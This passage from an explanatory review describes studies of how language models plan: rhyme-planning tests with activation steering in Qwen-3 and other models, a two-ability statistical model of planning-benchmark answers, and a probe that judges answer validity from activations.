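Rhyming requires a model to plan over more words. If it chooses the last word of a line early, it can write the rest of the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones showed little backward planning. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards chosen words in prose, forward and backward planning both increased with model size, but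 forward planning increased faster.

Maar and colleagues came to a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 models. For example, they averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference between these averages at the end of a first line, which could change the rhyme that a model produced many tokens later. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed.

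To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each second line, hid the first line and had the model fill in the missing word. If the second line had been leading up to a particular rhyme, the model should often choose a word with that sound even though it could no longer see the first line. Every model did so more often than chance, and Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion weights.

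This measure is easier to meet than Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. A line about a bird in the evening sky may make "light" a likely ending just because of its subject, and first lines that end in similar sounds may share subjects too. The steering experiments partly address this objection because they change the rhyme while keeping the first line the same. Still, a slight tendency over thousands of lines is weaker than a mechanism that selects a word and prepares for it. In both studies, information about the ending exists early, and the findings differ mostly in how much it shapes the words in between. A yes-or-no answer would depend on the measure and threshold chosen.

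### Two abilities that grow at different rates

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether language models differ along a single scale of planning ability. They used a benchmark of 1,040 questions about planning problems, divided into eight kinds. Some are about whether an action is possible now or what it would change. Others are about whether a fact can ever become true, or what has to happen at some point in every successful plan. In Sokoban, an example of the first group would be where a push will move a box, and an example of the second would be whether that box can ever reach a target.

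They tested models of various sizes from three families, with and without written reasoning, and compared several statistical models of the results. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, in which each question has a difficulty for each ability:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Multiplying the two probabilities means that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.27, and raising the first to 1 would increase that chance only to 0.3. A model that let the abilities compensate for each other predicted the answers barely better than a model with a single ability.

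Huang and colleagues call the two abilities *operational reasoning*, which concerns single actions and their immediate effects, and *structural enumeration*, which concerns what is reachable or unavoidable. Larger models and those that reasoned in writing were better at operational reasoning but barely better at structural enumeration. Letting models keep notes on visited states and dead ends did not generally make them more accurate overall than ordinary written reasoning did.

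Like the two tests in the small maze, the result suggests that planning is a matter of degree, but not on a single scale. However, the evidence comes from models' answers to questions, and two abilities identified statistically need not correspond to two mechanisms inside a model. The analysis also uses only a few dozen combinations of model and condition, so a different selection of models might divide the abilities differently.

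A model's answers can also understate what it has worked out. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for the models' own judgements. Because it was trained on the correct answers, the probe may have learned to work out some of the validity itself. But the gap resembles the one that Luo and colleagues found in navigation. A larger model may therefore score higher because it uses its predictions better, even if the predictions are no more accurate.
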